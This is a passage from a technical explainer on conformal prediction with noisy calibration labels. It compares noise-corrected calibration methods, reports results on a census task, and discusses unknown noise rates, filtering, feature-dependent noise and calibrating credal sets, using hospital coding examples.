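Both quantities on the right can be computed from the noisy calibration data. The method tries many thresholds and keeps the one at which the result equals the target. For a target of 0.90 with k = 10 and ε = 0.2, sets averaging two labels need a measured coverage of only 0.76, because (0.76 − 0.04)/0.8 = 0.90. Ordinary calibration would require a measured coverage of 0.90.

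This estimate has sampling error, so Penso and colleagues add a margin to the target coverage. For ε = 0.2 and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.07 with 1,000 calibration cases and 0.02 with 10,000, regardless of the number of classes. In practice, the method reached its target without the margin, so they found it too cautious. For other class-dependent noise, they multiply a table of counts by the inverse of the transition matrix.

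Sesia, Wang and Tong (2024), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, calibrate a separate threshold for each label so that coverage holds within each true class, which a hospital treating rare diseases needs. In the example above, every patient recorded as ill is truly ill. If diagnoses are omitted independently of the features, these patients are a representative sample of the ill, and calibrating the disease's threshold on them alone raises its coverage from 40% to 90%.

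When the recorded group is itself impure, Sesia and colleagues compute a coverage inflation factor for each class. It is the true coverage for that class minus the measured coverage at the same threshold, and it can be positive or negative. The Madrid diabetes code shows how it works. About 94.2% of the codes are correct, and about 6% of admissions without the code are for patients with diabetes. Suppose the sets include "diabetes" for 90% of coded and 10% of uncoded admissions. Each of these figures is a weighted average over patients with and without the disease. If F₁ and F₀ are the shares of those two groups whose sets include "diabetes", then

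0.942 F₁ + 0.058 F₀ = 0.90 and 0.060 F₁ + 0.940 F₀ = 0.10.

The solution is F₁ = 0.953, so the inflation factor is 0.053. The adaptive method subtracts the estimated factor from the target and adds a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 calibration records in each group, this margin is about 0.03, which cancels about half of the gain.

Sesia and colleagues prove that their method has at least the target coverage for every class, however poor the classifier is. Ordinary calibration within each class also reaches the target if the sets include a label at least as often for cases that truly have it as for cases of any other class, but nobody can check this condition directly from noisy labels. Sesia and colleagues' method doesn't need this condition, but like Penso and colleagues, they assume that the noise depends only on the true label.

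Clarkson and colleagues call their correction contamination-robust conformal prediction. According to Penso and colleagues, all three methods solve for essentially the same threshold and differ mainly in their margin for sampling error. In the other two methods, this margin grows with the number of classes, so they lose more efficiency on tasks with hundreds of classes. Those two also need the overall frequency of each true class, which a hospital may not know.

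### How much the correction gains

In *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, Wang (2026) compared the corrections with ordinary calibration in a test where only the labels were wrong. The task was to predict from census data whether Californians had a job. The test used the adaptive score and a coverage target of 90%.

| Noise level ε | Ordinary: coverage | Ordinary: mean set size | Contamination-robust: coverage | Contamination-robust: mean set size |
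|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.915 | 1.49 | 0.902 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.931 | 1.54 | 0.907 | 1.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.945 | 1.59 | 0.914 | 1.49 |

The formula for uniform noise with k = 2 gives 0.932 and 0.945 for ordinary calibration at the two higher noise levels, almost exactly the measured values. This suggests that the noise redrew labels uniformly at random, so ε = 0.2 means only 10% of labels were wrong.

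At ε = 0.2, if few sets were empty, about 54% of people received both labels under ordinary calibration and 47% after the correction. In a separate experiment on the same task, clean calibration labels gave a mean set size of 1.44, so the correction removed roughly three quarters of the excess set size caused by label noise. Most of the two-label sets were due to the difficulty of the task.

Wang also tested the method of Sesia and colleagues against ordinary calibration within each class. At ε = 0.2, the method raised the coverage of the worst-covered class from 0.910 to 0.916 and reduced the mean set size from 1.54 to 1.51. At ε = 0.1, the set size hardly changed. Both corrections used the true noise mechanism, which a hospital would not know.

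### When nobody knows the noise rate

Sometimes the noise rate is known by design. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) considers people who randomise their own labels before sending them to an untrusted analyst, who knows the randomisation probabilities. For other data, Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, suggests estimating the noise during training, which reintroduces the difficulties of estimating the transition matrix.

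Overestimating the noise rate gives too little coverage, and underestimating it gives too much. Suppose k = 10, the true ε is 0.2 and the sets average two labels. A user who assumes 0.3 accepts a measured coverage of 0.69, which corresponds to a true coverage of 81%. A user who assumes 0.1 requires 0.83, which corresponds to 99%. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) also found that assuming too little noise gave wider intervals and too much coverage for numerical predictions. If a user knows only that ε lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the safe choice is 0.1. Overestimating the noise was also the more dangerous mistake for a reject option.

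Sesia and colleagues have a version of their method for when the user knows the transition matrix only within a confidence region. The prediction sets keep their coverage guarantee but get larger as the region widens. The region represents uncertainty about the noise much as a credal set does.

Another response is to remove suspicious records before calibrating. Wang shows that a filter based only on the features cannot lower the share of wrong labels when the noise leaves the features unchanged, because it keeps mislabelled and correctly labelled records equally often. Liu, Jin and Han (2026), in *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling*, also use the labels. They train classifiers on many random subsets and flag the records whose subsets have the highest average error. They designed the method for training data, but a user could apply it to calibration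 records too. But in their illustration with 1,000 records, a wrong label raised the average noise level of its subsets by only 0.0015, and they drew two million subsets to make the difference visible.

Filtering by label can also remove correct but surprising labels. If the calibration data are clean and a filter discards the 5% of records with the highest scores, the 90th percentile of the remaining scores is the 85.5th percentile of the original scores, so coverage falls from 90% to 85.5%.

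### When the noise depends on the case

All of these corrections can fail when the noise rate varies with the features. In the X-ray example, noise reverses 40% of the labels of blurry images and 10% of those of sharp ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Suppose the sets for blurry images average 1.8 labels and have 95% true coverage, while those for sharp images average 1.1 labels and have 75%. Measured coverage is then 91% for blurry images and 71% for sharp ones, or 81% overall. Correcting with the average noise rate of 25% gives an estimate of 89.5%, but the true coverage is 85%.

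The osteoporosis codes entered after every bone scan cause a worse problem. A classifier that has learned to predict osteoporosis after every scan has a measured coverage of 100% for these patients, but its true coverage is 75%. Wang points out more generally that when contamination can take any form, contaminated data alone cannot identify the true coverage.

Prediction sets can keep their coverage guarantee if the user calibrates on a small clean sample. The classifier can still train on millions of noisy records, since errors there only make the sets larger. In Wang's census task, calibrating directly on 32 clean cases gave 92% coverage with a mean set size of 1.51, and 512 clean cases gave 90% coverage with a mean set size of 1.43. Using the same cases to audit an existing prediction rule was much less useful. The rule's coverage was very close to 90%, but even with 512 cases the audit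 certified only about 88% on average. The clean cases have to be a random sample of future patients. The Madrid reviewers checked roughly equal numbers of coded and uncoded files, so a conformal method would have to reweight them.

### Calibrating credal sets

Conformal calibration can also be applied to the credal set. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) uses training and calibration cases that each have a distribution over labels, such as the share of annotators who chose each label. The score can be the distance between the predicted and true distributions. The credal set for a new case contains every distribution whose distance from the prediction is below the calibrated threshold, so it contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the model.

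A skeptical classifier that uses this credal set will include the most probable label in its answer with probability at least 1 − α. This differs from ordinary coverage, because the most probable label may not be the true one. For a fair coin, a credal set that contains 0.5 is correct, but predicting either side alone is right only half the time.

The shares of annotators choosing each label are noisy estimates of the true distribution, so the guarantee holds only for the noisy shares. Javanmardi and colleagues restore the guarantee for the true distribution by raising the threshold, provided they know a bound on the noise. For example, if the distance is total variation and the shares are always within 0.1 of the true distribution, adding 0.1 to the threshold is enough. This doesn't help when only one coder labeled each item, because one label gives almost no information about the distribution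 behind it.

A second approach starts from a credal set and looks for the smallest prediction set that has the required coverage under every distribution in it. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which label A has probability between 0.6 and 0.7, B between 0.3 and 0.4, and C between 0 and 0.1. The set {A, B} contains the true label with probability at least 0.9 under every distribution in the credal set. A skeptical classifier with the zero-one loss would return only A, because A is always more probable than B, and would be wrong in up to 40% of such cases.

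The method can include a label at random to avoid overshooting the target. If the required coverage is 0.95, {A, B} is too small and {A, B, C} is larger than necessary. The smallest solution always includes A and B and includes C half of the time, which gives a worst-case coverage of 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. In general, a linear program finds these inclusion probabilities by checking the corners of the credal set.

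If the credal set contains the true distribution, this coverage holds for each patient, which ordinary conformal prediction cannot guarantee. A credal set built from badly coded records may not contain the true distribution. In that case, the method adjusts the required coverage using calibration cases with known label distributions, and the target coverage then holds with high probability over the data. Discharge records do not supply these distributions, so a hospital would need several independent reviewers for each calibration case.
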